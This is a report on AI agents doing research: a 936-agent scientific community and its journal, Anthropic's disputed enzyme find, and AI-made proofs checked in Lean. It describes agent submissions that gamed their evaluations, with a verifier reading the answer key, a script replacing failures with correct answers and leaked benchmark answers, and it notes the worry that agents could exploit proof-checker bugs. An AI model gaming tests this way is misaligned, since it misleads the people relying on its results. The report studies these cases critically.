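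### What people supplied

The project began with one laboratory, then grew to five and finally to 35. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) reports that the people running the laboratories supplied hardware, budgets and research topics. The rules required them to leave coding, debugging and editing to the agents. This division of work comes closest to Level 4 on King's scale, where people set only broad goals and limits.

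About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. The agents wrote 936 studies and exchanged around 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms they had opened themselves. Blizovsky (2026) reports in *936 סוכני בינה מלאכותית ניהלו קהילה מדעית משלהם במשך שלושה חודשים* that the subjects ranged from machine learning to solar physics and checks of medical research. But most experiments involved training or examining open-weight language models, which anyone can download, with at most 14 billion parameters. These models are small enough by current standards that other agents could rerun the work.

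The agents also kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers, about 2,050 per study, to the output files they came from. The manuscripts, code, data, reviews and chat logs are all public. Few of the systems that Ding and colleagues examined left a comparable record.

### Corrections, failures and recomputed results

According to Maier, several good habits appeared without anyone imposing them. Of the 62 agents in the first laboratory, 20 announced a total of 32 corrections to their own work before publishing it, often within hours of announcing a result. Agents in the 800-run study mostly noted serious flaws without changing their conclusions, but they worked alone and nobody was waiting to use their results. The number of corrections doesn't show how many errors remained.

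The agents reported failure freely. Only 22.6% of the studies concluded that the main hypothesis held up. Other agents cited negative results as often as positive ones once both earned the same credit. The low success rate could reflect honest reporting, but it could also come from weak hypotheses or tests too small to detect a real effect.

In audits, agents recomputed headline findings from the saved output files and got the reported result for every claim they tested. In *Into the Unknown*, by contrast, most submissions contradicted their own files. The ledger is probably much of the reason the audited claims held up. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had expected that tying each number to its source would prevent most misattribution, but nobody has compared agents with and without such a ledger on the same tasks.

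### Reading the paper and running the code

In the final week, one laboratory founded the *Journal of Agent Research*, with agents as its editor and referees. It handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65 in model fees, or less than four cents each. The referees read only the text of each submission.

At one point the journal's credit ran out and the referees stopped work. The editor read the code of three waiting submissions instead, and within 15 minutes it had found a serious problem in each:

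- a program meant to verify answers looked them up in the answer key;
- a prompt gave the model the very functions it was supposed to discover;
- a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

A hundred seconds after the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew it. Without the leak, the submission's accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

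In a test with 16 drafts, the text-only referees caught the flaw in 11. They then raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. In the editor's words, such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one".

With these figures, an objection gives an editor almost no information about whether a paper hides a flaw. If half of a journal's submissions hide a flaw and half disclose it, an objection raises the chance that a given submission hides one from 50% to 11 / (11 + 10), or about 52%. The referees weren't necessarily wrong to object, since a weakness can still matter after an author admits it.

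A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into individual scripts and ran them on the data the agents had deposited.

| Referee's label | Criticisms tested | Headline conclusion overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 156 | 77 (49%) |
| Minor | 120 | 24 (20%) |

The referees' criticisms were useful mainly as suggestions for what to test. About half of the major ones did not overturn the conclusion. Of the 101 that proved fatal, the referees had labelled nearly a quarter as minor. The table counts criticisms, and several may concern the same study, so it does not show that half of the studies were wrong. Criticisms that someone can turn into a script may also be more concrete than the rest.

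Many conclusions failed even though every audited number was correct, because the audits checked only whether the saved outputs gave the reported number. The scripts tested whether the conclusion survived a further analysis, which is a much harder standard.

Maier reports that the text-only judges also had a more basic weakness, as all 21 configurations tested failed a simple sanity check against text with scrambled words. And because many agents ran on the same model families, they shared blind spots. Mixing models should help. In Litvak's test, individual systems caught between 30 and 71 of the 100 planted errors, but together they caught 93 because the errors they missed overlapped only partly. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, an issue of a newsletter on AI in science, describes MoltJournal, a similar server for agents that draws its review panels from different model families where possible.

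### Is this a weakness of AI review in general?

Other tests of text-based review had mixed results. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) had four language models review 200 articles from journals such as *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. The models recommended major revision or rejection in 605 of 800 reviews, but one did so for 17.5% of the articles and another for all of them. When Hamroun planted one flaw in each article, the models found between 17% and 60.5% of them. Human reviewers are not clearly better, since they missed most of the planted faults in the trials that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite.

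Gary King and Steven Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with reviews by well-paid experts that editors and authors had judged unusually good. King and Worthington found the AI reviews better on every measure they could construct. King and Worthington also cite two recent comparisons with conflicting results. At *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT on 119 articles. At a cardiology journal, two editors who did not know which reviews were AI-written preferred the AI reviews on five of seven criteria, across 40 manuscripts.

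Most of this is compatible with what happened at the agents' journal. An agent can write a review that is thorough, clear and more useful than a person's, and still be unable to detect a script that overwrites failed attempts, because the text contains no sign of it. A human referee with only the text would miss it too.

AI reviewers have an advantage when they can access a paper's code. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. Several were impressed that the AI had opened the authors' code, and in one case a check of the code fully confirmed the AI's claim that test data had leaked. One scientist wrote that a "Human reviewer would not open up the raw code to find this out". However, some of the scientists had not read all the code themselves or had used Claude Code to confirm the AI's point,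 so their agreement isn't fully independent.

### When "not significant" becomes "no effect"

The agents did worst at interpreting correct numbers, which running the code cannot check. Of 552 abstracts with null results, 68% treated a non-significant result as proof that no effect existed. Those abstracts, about 375 in all, made up 40% of everything the community produced.

A result is conventionally called significant if chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time. A non-significant result means that the data are compatible with no effect, but they may also be compatible with a large one.

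Suppose an agent tests whether a new training method improves a model. It gives the old and new versions n questions each, drawn separately, and they answer shares p₁ and p₂ correctly. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences that fit the data, is

(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

Here are three possible outcomes:

| Questions per version | Old | New | 95% interval for the improvement (points) | What the agent can conclude |
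|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 68% | −5 to +21 | Very little |
| 1,000 | 60% | 68% | +4 to +12 | The method helps |
| 10,000 | 60.0% | 60.3% | −1.1 to +1.7 | Any improvement is below 2 points |

The first and third results are non-significant. An agent that concluded "the method has no effect" from the first would have dismissed a possible eight-point improvement, which the second row shows a larger test could have detected. Only the third result supports a claim of no important effect, and only if the agent had decided beforehand that a difference of less than two points would not matter. For medical trials, *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) recommends comparing the interval with the smallest difference that would matter.

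People make the same mistake just as often. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (*Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, 2025) examined 599 articles from ten journals and estimate that between 76% and 85% of psychology articles that discuss a non-significant finding misread it as the absence of an effect. They also cite an earlier study of 132 abstracts, closer to what Ahmad and colleagues measured, which found a rate of 72%. The comparison is imperfect because psychology is a different field, the counting rules differed, and Murphy and colleagues' own coders at first agreed on only 79% of statements. Still, the agents, at 68%, seem to share this habit with human authors.

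Misreading a null result as evidence of no effect may do more harm in a community of agents, because there are so many null results. Murphy and colleagues worry that a false "no effect" discourages others from studying the question. The agents in the six-day test similarly dropped their own best ideas after small, inconclusive tests.

Some of the agents' other misreadings seem less likely to come from a person. They plotted thousands of rate-limit errors, which a service returns when it receives too many requests, and interpreted the curve as a "collapse" of self-improvement. The journal's referees flagged overclaiming in about three-quarters of submissions, close to the 78% in the 800-run study, but these were the same text-only referees who objected to most of the corrected drafts.

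### Blind ratings against human preprints

Ahmad and colleagues compared 202 of the agents' studies with 202 matched human preprints from the same months. Two Gemini models read the full texts without author information and scored them on a 10-point scale.

| Criterion | Agents' average minus humans' |
|---|---|
| Claims match the evidence | +2.08 |
| Experimental rigour | +2.01 |
| Detail needed to reproduce the work | +1.27 |
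| Significance | −0.30 |
| Novelty | −0.39 |

The agents' overall advantage in rigor came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured procedure for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories scored slightly below the human preprints, but the difference was not significant. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reported that the agents' research was more rigorous than people's, but the result is better evidence for that laboratory's procedure than for agents in general. The procedure may also have contributed to the low novelty scores, since a replication is not meant to be new.

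The raters are the other weak point. If the two Gemini models were no better than the 21 text-only configurations that failed the scrambled-word check, their scores deserve little trust. The top row of the table is particularly hard to believe because it shows agents beating people by two points at matching claims to evidence, even though most of the agents' abstracts with null results claimed too much. Human authors may overclaim even more, or the raters may have rewarded cautious wording, which language models produce easily.

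*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI reviewers favour papers written by AI. Three models scored 100 human papers and AI-written papers on matching topics, and all three gave the AI papers higher scores, by between 0.14 and 0.33 points out of 10. People then compared the 15 pairs in which the models had favoured the AI paper most. They preferred the human paper in 57% of judgments and the AI paper in 33%. This shows that people did not share the models' preference, but 30 judgments are too few to establish that they preferred the human papers.

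*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) offers a less worrying explanation, at least for papers people write with AI help. Model reviewers are generally more lenient than human reviewers, especially towards weak papers, and AI-assisted papers are more often weak.

In Li and colleagues' test, Gemini favoured AI papers by 0.14 points on the overall score. A bias of that size is much too small to account for a lead of two points on rigour, but it could matter for novelty, where the gap was 0.39. If a similar bias affected the novelty scores, the human papers' true lead would be nearer half a point.

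Novelty is also the quality one would least want a language model to judge. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) describes a survey in which 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated ideas based on their own papers. Automated evaluators, including the best current models, agreed only weakly with the scientists.

### New ideas in continual learning

The second comparison counts what each paper contributed rather than scoring it. It covers continual learning, the agents' largest line of research, which aims to teach a model new things without making it forget old ones. Ahmad and colleagues compared the agents' 125 core studies with 166 papers on the subject that leading machine-learning and language conferences accepted in 2025 and 2026.

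| Contribution | Human papers | Agents' studies |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting | 90% | 20% |
| Proposed a fix that beat the strongest baseline | 76% | 11% |

Most of the agents' studies diagnosed a problem in a test environment the agents had built, and stopped there. When agents and people asked the same question, only the people turned the answer into a method or benchmark that others in the field could use.

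The human papers had already passed selection at top conferences, while the agents' studies had not. If a conference had accepted 40 of the 125 agent studies, matching the 32% acceptance rate of ICLR's main conference in 2025, and its reviewers had picked all 25 that introduced something new, the share of such studies would rise to 25 of 40, or about 63%. If the reviewers had instead picked every study whose fix worked, the share with working fixes would be 14 of 40, or 35%. These are upper limits, because real reviewers select far less well, so selection can explain a good part of the gap but not all of it.

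Incentives probably also explain some of the difference. Conferences reward novelty, so human authors have an incentive to present a small variation as a new metric or problem setting. The agents' community gave negative results the same credit as positive ones, and an agent that can earn credit by carefully diagnosing a problem has less reason to try to fix it.

The effect of the limit on model size is harder to judge. If the strongest baseline was designed for larger models or needs more computing than an agent had available, the limit helps explain why few agents beat it. It does little to explain the result in the first row, because a researcher can invent a method, a metric or a problem setting with a very small model. The limit also restricts what the whole study can show. In a field where nobody can test a claim by running code, the agents could not do the kind of checking they did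 best, and there is no reason to expect their ideas to be better.

The novelty gap was modest in the blind ratings but very large in the continual learning comparison. Some of the difference comes from the human papers, since some of the preprints in the first comparison had not been accepted by a conference. Some of it may come from the raters, because good prose can sway a rating more easily than a count of contributions, though the count is a cruder measure. *NeuriCo*, which describes an open-source co-scientist system, reaches a similar conclusion from 180 runs on more than 60 machine learning ideas. Its agents surveyed the literature well and reported null results honestly, but "they cannot judge research quality".

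The community also built little on its own findings. If later studies had extended earlier ones, they should have formed long chains in which one study cites a second, which cites a third, but the chains were no deeper than random citation would produce. Ahmad and colleagues also ran controlled trials, in which agents that could see one another's scores explored less and converged on whichever approach was ahead early on. This adds to the existing tendency of language models to propose similar hypotheses.

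## Anthropic's enzyme search and the dispute over who discovered what

On 23 September 2026, while the 936 agents were still at work, Anthropic published *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*. It credits Claude agents with finding the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Within days, a biologist in Copenhagen responded that his team already knew about the system and had shared its unpublished work with Claude.

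### What the agents found

CRISPR is a defence that many bacteria use against viruses. A bacterium stores short pieces of viral DNA in its own genome, with the same short sequence repeated between them. It copies the stored pieces into RNA, and proteins called Cas use these RNAs as guides to find matching DNA and cut it. Biologists turned this into a gene-editing tool by supplying their own guides. They first reported the repeats in 1987, in *E. coli*, and took another 20 years to show by experiment that the repeats help bacteria resist viruses.

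Anthropic's agents were looking for new systems built around a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. They reported one in jumbo phages, unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. The accompanying technical paper, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues), calls it ART, short for array-associated reverse transcriptases. The system consists of the enzyme's gene, a partner gene and an array of repeating units, each about 200 DNA letters long.

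The system resembles CRISPR in this layout. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the arrays contain 3 to 21 copies of a repeat and that none has the Cas genes that accompany CRISPR. Anthropic acknowledges that earlier studies had already identified the enzyme, and its claim to novelty is about the pattern around it.

Laboratory tests showed that the array produces a set of distinct short RNAs. In existing data on a phage that infects *Staphylococcus*, they accounted for up to 8% of phage RNA a quarter of an hour into the infection. Making so much of them probably benefits the phage. But Yoon and colleagues had not shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on these RNAs, and they did not know what ART does for the phage. When Anthropic updated its announcement on 28 October, it still described the function as unknown.

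### What people did and what Claude did

The scientists gave Claude one brief, to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins. One agent planned and carried out each task, a second reviewed it, and the agents could add tasks as they went. They ran on Claude Mythos 5 for 21.5 hours, in 949 sessions. Constantin reports that they collected about 200,000 reverse transcriptase clusters, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and sent 19 reports to human reviewers.

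An agent found ART during a side investigation. While looking through the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme, it noted a repetition it had spotted "by eye". Before reporting the find, it counted the repeats, checked whether any known system looked similar and searched for earlier publications. Yoon and colleagues argue that conventional search software would miss this kind of anomaly because it sorts sequences by features people chose in advance. A human expert can notice something unexpected but cannot read billions of sequences.

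| Stage | Who did the work |
|---|---|
| Choosing the enzyme family and database | Anthropic's scientists |
| Searching for 21.5 hours and writing 19 reports | Claude |
| Reviewing the reports | Anthropic's scientists |
| Analysing ART further | The scientists directed, and Claude wrote and ran the code |
| Laboratory tests | Anthropic's scientists |

Anthropic's accounts differ on how much of the work humans did. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026), a blog post that compares the company's documents, quotes the announcement as saying that the scientists' involvement was "limited to the initial prompt and the lab work". But the technical paper says that after the search "the authors directed the analysis". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the find as "mostly, though not entirely, by Claude".

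On King's scale, the search comes close to Level 3, because the agents chose their own steps within a question that people had set, but the project as a whole is nearer Level 2.

### Is an unusual pattern a discovery?

Some biologists objected to the word "discovery". One wrote in a widely shared post that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the system does. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), which summarizes an article by James O'Donnell in MIT Technology Review, reports that the chief executive of the drugmaker Eli Lilly endorsed the post. Anthropic had completed only the first step on the usual path to a breakthrough. O'Donnell describes that path in the Japanese edition, MITテクノロジーレビュー's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ*, as finding an odd sequence, working out what the enzyme does, and then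 learning to make it do something useful.

A similar system shows how much the second step adds. Feng Zhang's laboratory at MIT found a family of proteins whose genes sit next to regularly spaced repeats, mostly in viruses that infect bacteria. These repeats encode RNA guides, as they do in CRISPR, according to MIT's McGovern Institute. The guides lead the proteins to a specific place in the genome, where some of the proteins cut the DNA, MIT News reported when the work appeared in *Science* in February 2025. Zhang's team could therefore say what the system does and why it might be useful for gene editing.

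Work on another reverse transcriptase, DRT9, gives an idea of the experiments that ART still needs. Bacteria use DRT9 against phages. In *Protein-primed homopolymer synthesis by an antiviral reverse transcriptase*, Tang, Žedaveinytė, Burman and colleagues determined its structure and showed that an RNA holds the complex together and serves as the template for the DNA that the enzyme makes. They also identified the parts of the enzyme that probably start the copying, and found that signals from the phage and the bacterium control it.

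The objection to the word "discovery" is fair, but the search may deserve more credit. Finding a new family can be hard. Zhang's team needed a protein language model to sort its hits, because they can be too varied for standard methods. Zhang, a leading specialist, read Anthropic's paper before publication and called the finding "genuinely intriguing". The agents produced a lead that Zhang thought worth following, which is useful even if nothing comes of it.

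The lead may not have been new. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the New York Times, "Many of us know about these systems". Amodei acknowledged that a Stanford team had earlier found a system similar in some ways.

### The Copenhagen team

The most specific challenge came from Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen who had worked on these enzymes for years. *UG/Abi*, an earlier paper by Mestre, Gao and colleagues, described a highly diverse family of bacterial reverse transcriptases with defence functions. Zhang was a co-author.

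Mestre told the New York Times that his team had first come across the jumbo-phage enzymes in 2022, nicknamed them "jumbotrons" and known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had published none of this, but it had been sharing its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of the New York Times story. Team members used Anthropic's models to write code and draft manuscripts.

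In Hunt's *Anthropic’s announcement of a ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), a CNN article, Mestre called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding". He was more precise in an interview with the news agency Anadolu, which the Turkish newspaper Sabah carried on 16 October in *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026). He said that the overlap involves the same genes in the same viruses, not just similar families of proteins, and that Claude had access through extensions to parts of his research environment, including project files on Google Drive and messages on Slack.

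Anthropic replied that it was not aware of any earlier published work describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team had no access to those transcripts. The first statement is compatible with everything Mestre says, since his team had not published. The other two contradict the idea of a leak, but outsiders cannot check them.

Mestre, who has stopped using Claude, initially worried that Anthropic had used his team's information to train later models. He did not accuse the company of deliberate copying, and told CNN that the more likely explanation was that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. In the October interview he said he could not tell whether Claude had drawn on his unpublished work. Even if it hadn't, he would call the result AI-assisted research, because the agents received a narrow biological problem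 and a dataset that experts had already computed.

The technical paper offers some support for Mestre's explanation, because it describes more human direction than the announcement does. But that direction came after the search, and according to the paper, nobody intervened while the agents were running. If people steered the agents towards ART, they must have done so beforehand, through the wording of the brief, the choice of database or what they had learned from earlier trial searches.

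### Why independence is hard to establish

Priority and independence are separate questions. Mestre's team may have noticed the repeats first, Anthropic published first, and the agents may still have found them without any help from Copenhagen. Scientists usually settle priority by publication date, with notebooks as evidence when two groups disagree. Independence is harder to show for a language model, because information can reach it by several routes:

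- **Training.** A model usually cannot identify which part of its training data an idea came from. If someone asks, it will generate a plausible answer, which is not a record of what happened.
- **Tools.** An agent may read web pages, files or messages during its work. This route does leave a trace, provided that someone keeps the full log.
- **People.** Biologists who write a brief hear talks and read drafts by others in their field. They can pass on a hint without mentioning it, or even noticing it.
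- **Scattered public clues.** A system that many specialists know about may appear in a thesis, a conference abstract or the notes attached to a DNA sequence, without a paper devoted to it.

In the earlier dispute over Google's Co-Scientist, critics could point to published clues, but here the most important material was private. A literature search cannot find private material, so the agent's search before filing its report is evidence about whether the finding was already published, but little evidence about whether the agent reached it independently. A correct result also does not settle who deserves credit, even in mathematics, where a computer can check the proof.

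The best evidence for independence is in the session transcripts, which show an agent noticing the repeats in the DNA it was examining. Yoon and colleagues link this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This evidence makes it plausible that the model could have found ART from the sequence alone, but doesn't rule out that training made the model more likely to examine that enzyme or to consider the repeats worth reporting.

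The match between the two findings is also weaker evidence of a leak than it first appears. Its weight depends on how likely the agents were to find ART without one:

odds of a leak after the match = odds before × P(match if there was a leak) / P(match if there was none)

Suppose the odds were 20 to 1 against a leak before anyone compared the findings, and that a leak would have made a match certain. If an independent search would find ART half the time, the match only halves the odds against a leak, to 10 to 1. If an independent search would find it 1% of the time, the odds become 5 to 1 in favour of a leak.

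The two main criticisms therefore both depend on how hard the pattern is to find, which nobody has measured, and a stronger case for one weakens the other. If the pattern is easy to find and many specialists know about it, the achievement is smaller, but an independent match is unsurprising. If it is hard to find, the agents' work is more impressive, but a leak becomes a more serious possibility.

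### Records that could settle the dispute

Most of the useful evidence belongs to Anthropic, and the Copenhagen team has the rest.

| Question | Evidence needed | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Did people steer the search? | All drafts of the brief, and logs of any earlier searches | Anthropic |
| Did the agents read anything about ART? | Complete logs of all 949 sessions, including pages and files opened | Anthropic |
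| Was the team's work in the training data? | A search of the data for its gene lists, sequences and draft text | Anthropic |
| Did employees see the conversations? | Access logs for the team's accounts | Anthropic |
| When did the team find the repeats? | Dated files, messages and analysis code | Copenhagen team |
| What did the team tell Claude, and when? | Chat histories and the permissions it gave to extensions | Both |

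Neither side could easily publish all of this, since the training data is confidential and the team's research is unfinished, but an independent auditor could examine it under a confidentiality agreement. Searching the training data for the nickname "jumbotron" would produce many false matches, because it is also the name of a giant stadium screen, unless the auditor combined it with terms from phage biology. A search for exact wording would also miss paraphrases.

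Anthropic could test whether the agents needed the Copenhagen team's information by repeating the search with a model trained before the team first mentioned the repeats to Claude. If that model also found ART, it would show that the agents did not need the information, but a failure could simply mean that the older model was less capable. Researchers could also plant artificial repeats next to unrelated genes. If an agent flagged those as readily as the real ones, it would be responding to the pattern rather than to anything it had learned about these viruses.

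Mestre wants AI companies to state clearly how long they keep data and to ask for explicit consent instead of relying on vague default settings. He also wants them to separate the data a model reads while working from the data used for training, and to let researchers audit which connected services an agent can access. Scientists can protect their claim to priority without revealing their results by publishing a cryptographic hash of a dated draft. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it would almost certainly change if the file were altered. If scientists publish the hash before sharing the draft with an AI system, they can later prove that the draft already existed, although the hash would not show whether the system had learned from it.

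## Mathematics, where a computer can check the result

The results in mathematics support much firmer conclusions than the dispute over Anthropic's enzyme system does. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems proved several famous conjectures that had been open for decades, and computers checked the most important proofs line by line. These proofs are the strongest evidence that AI can make discoveries.

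### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so precisely that a computer can check them. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, gives Mathlib as the main reason for using it. Mathlib is a large library of definitions and theorems that Lean has already checked, so a new proof can build on them. A very short proof looks like this:

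```
theorem square_49 : ∃ n : ℕ, n * n = 49 := ⟨7, rfl⟩
```

The statement before the `:=` means that some natural number n gives 49 when multiplied by itself. The proof after it gives 7 as the number, and `rfl` makes Lean compute both sides and check that they are equal. With 8 instead of 7, Lean would get 64 and reject the proof. A long proof is a chain of small steps like this, and each one has to follow from a definition, an earlier theorem or a rule of logic. Lean runs the same check whether a mathematician or a language model supplied the 7.

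In Lean, a small program called the kernel does the final checking. A bug in the kernel could let a false proof through, and in 2026 AI models became very good at finding such bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes the worry that an agent might exploit a bug instead of doing the work, a form of reward hacking, but had never seen an agent do this unless asked to. Lean's developers responded by adding more kernels. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude, under Breitner's close supervision, wrote one of them, con-leche, and a proof that it is consistent. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

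### Proving the wrong statement

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement says what its author meant. The twin prime conjecture, for example, says that there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 is also prime. Someone might write it like this:

```
∀ N : ℕ, ∃ p > N, p.Prime → (p + 2).Prime
```

This means that for every number N there is a larger number p such that, if p is prime, then p + 2 is prime. But an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false, so any large even number will do for p. Lean would accept a one-line proof that shows nothing about twin primes. The condition should have been "p is prime and p + 2 is prime".

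Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London gives an example of the opposite mistake, a statement that is too strong, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive integers and n is at least 3. A careless version covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include 0, and is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as a well-formed statement, but nobody can prove it. The failure to find a proof therefore exposes a statement that is too strong, but not one that is too weak, since that can still be proved.

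Buzzard also looked at the hundreds of mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main result. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. Three papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error.

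Checking a statement can take a lot of work. Another company, Axiom, announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. Stating the theorem requires about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked them all.

Lean also does not measure a result's importance. It checks the fact about 49 in the same way as a theorem that mathematicians have wanted to prove for a century.

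### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

The hypothesis matters because these zeros determine how irregularly the primes are spread. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and a standard formula predicts about 78,628, an error of about 130. If the hypothesis holds, the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number one counts up to. For one million, that square root is 1,000. A zero off the line would produce larger swings in the error.

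*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, an online guide, describes how the proof rules out such swings in three steps. The hardest step limits how far certain sums over primes can rise, across arbitrarily late stretches of numbers. Standard analysis then shows that a zero to the right of the line would break this limit, and a known symmetry of the zeta function excludes zeros to the left.

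The first step adapts a method that Sergei Stepanov used to prove an analogue of the hypothesis in another part of mathematics. Stepanov built a polynomial that had many repeated zeros at each point he wanted to count. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has ten at each point, there can be at most ten points. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of repeated zeros. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of how he and Claude got around this. Alpöge found a simplified problem in which two ideas worked together, then steered Claude to the corresponding situation for the primes. Claude suggested imitating the repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another, and making the chain about √X steps long for a sum over the numbers up to X. Alpöge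 says this length is the suggestion that will most astonish other mathematicians.

People contributed a great deal to the proof. Alpöge chose the problem and guided the work for months. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who says the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Alpöge's timeline begins with a result that OpenAI's AI had produced, released on 6 October. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says the proof, apparently unlike other recent AI results, needed the expertise of the person guiding it. But Alpöge says that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end and supplied technical mastery that he lacked.

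Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean code but no paper, because a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. The outline in his announcement made little sense to other experts. One told Quanta, "The only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization."

A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that it proves the version of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, and several kernels, including con-leche, had accepted it. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) points out that checking a major proof usually takes months. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft of a different proof, written by hand. Within hours, readers using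 AI models had reported problems in it.

Understanding the proof is taking longer. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Others began to simplify the argument at once. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), published on 2 December, gives a short derivation that builds on two of these efforts. It does not yet derive one of the estimates it needs, so for now readers have to take that estimate from the Lean proof.

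People had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a test of advanced AI, a point that Mowshowitz quotes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. There is therefore less reason here to suspect that AI companies announce whichever famous problems happen to suit their models. Just before the announcement, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a solution around 2035.

### Quantum Yang–Mills theory

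In 1954 the physicists Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down a type of theory that later became central to particle physics, as 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026) recounts. One version describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists have calculated with it for half a century, often by replacing space and time with a fine grid. But nobody had proved that a consistent theory remains in four dimensions when the grid becomes infinitely fine. That proof is half of a million-dollar Millennium Prize problem set by the Clay Mathematics Institute. The other half, the mass gap, is to prove that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero.

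OpenAI announced a proof of the first half on 26 October 2026. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and says that OpenAI asked outside experts to organise groups to interpret them. David Gross, a Nobel laureate who helped to develop the theory of the strong force, chaired the Yang–Mills committee. Another member was Arthur Jaffe, who co-wrote the official description of the prize problem.

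The committee spent most of November on the theorem's formal statement. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues reported that they were checking whether the Lean definitions matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. By their fourth report, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), they had found that the formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to show that OpenAI had constructed Yang–Mills theory and not something else. They wrote stronger tests, and the construction passed.

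Lean can quickly check a proof of either the Riemann hypothesis or the Yang–Mills statement. The Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted its wording before anyone had a proof, but OpenAI wrote the Yang–Mills statement itself, so experts needed weeks to decide what the company had proved.

Douglas and colleagues also concluded that the earlier work on which the construction rests "is not properly credited". No proof checker could have found this fault, because a formal proof has to contain or import every theorem it uses but doesn't have to record who first thought of them. Even when earlier work is fully acknowledged, people can disagree about how much credit its authors deserve for the new result. In May, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture using difficult mathematics that people had developed. Quanta reports that Tim Gowers, a Fields Medalist,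 thinks no human should get credit for the solution.

### Waves, polyhedra and quantum computers

On the same day, OpenAI announced a second proof, this one of the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991. Waves can pile up at one point for an instant, and the conjecture limits how sharply they can focus on average over a period of time. It implies the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room a needle needs to turn through every direction. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case of Kakeya only in 2025, and OpenAI's result covers every dimension. OpenAI's system found the proof on 18 October and translated it into Lean a day later.

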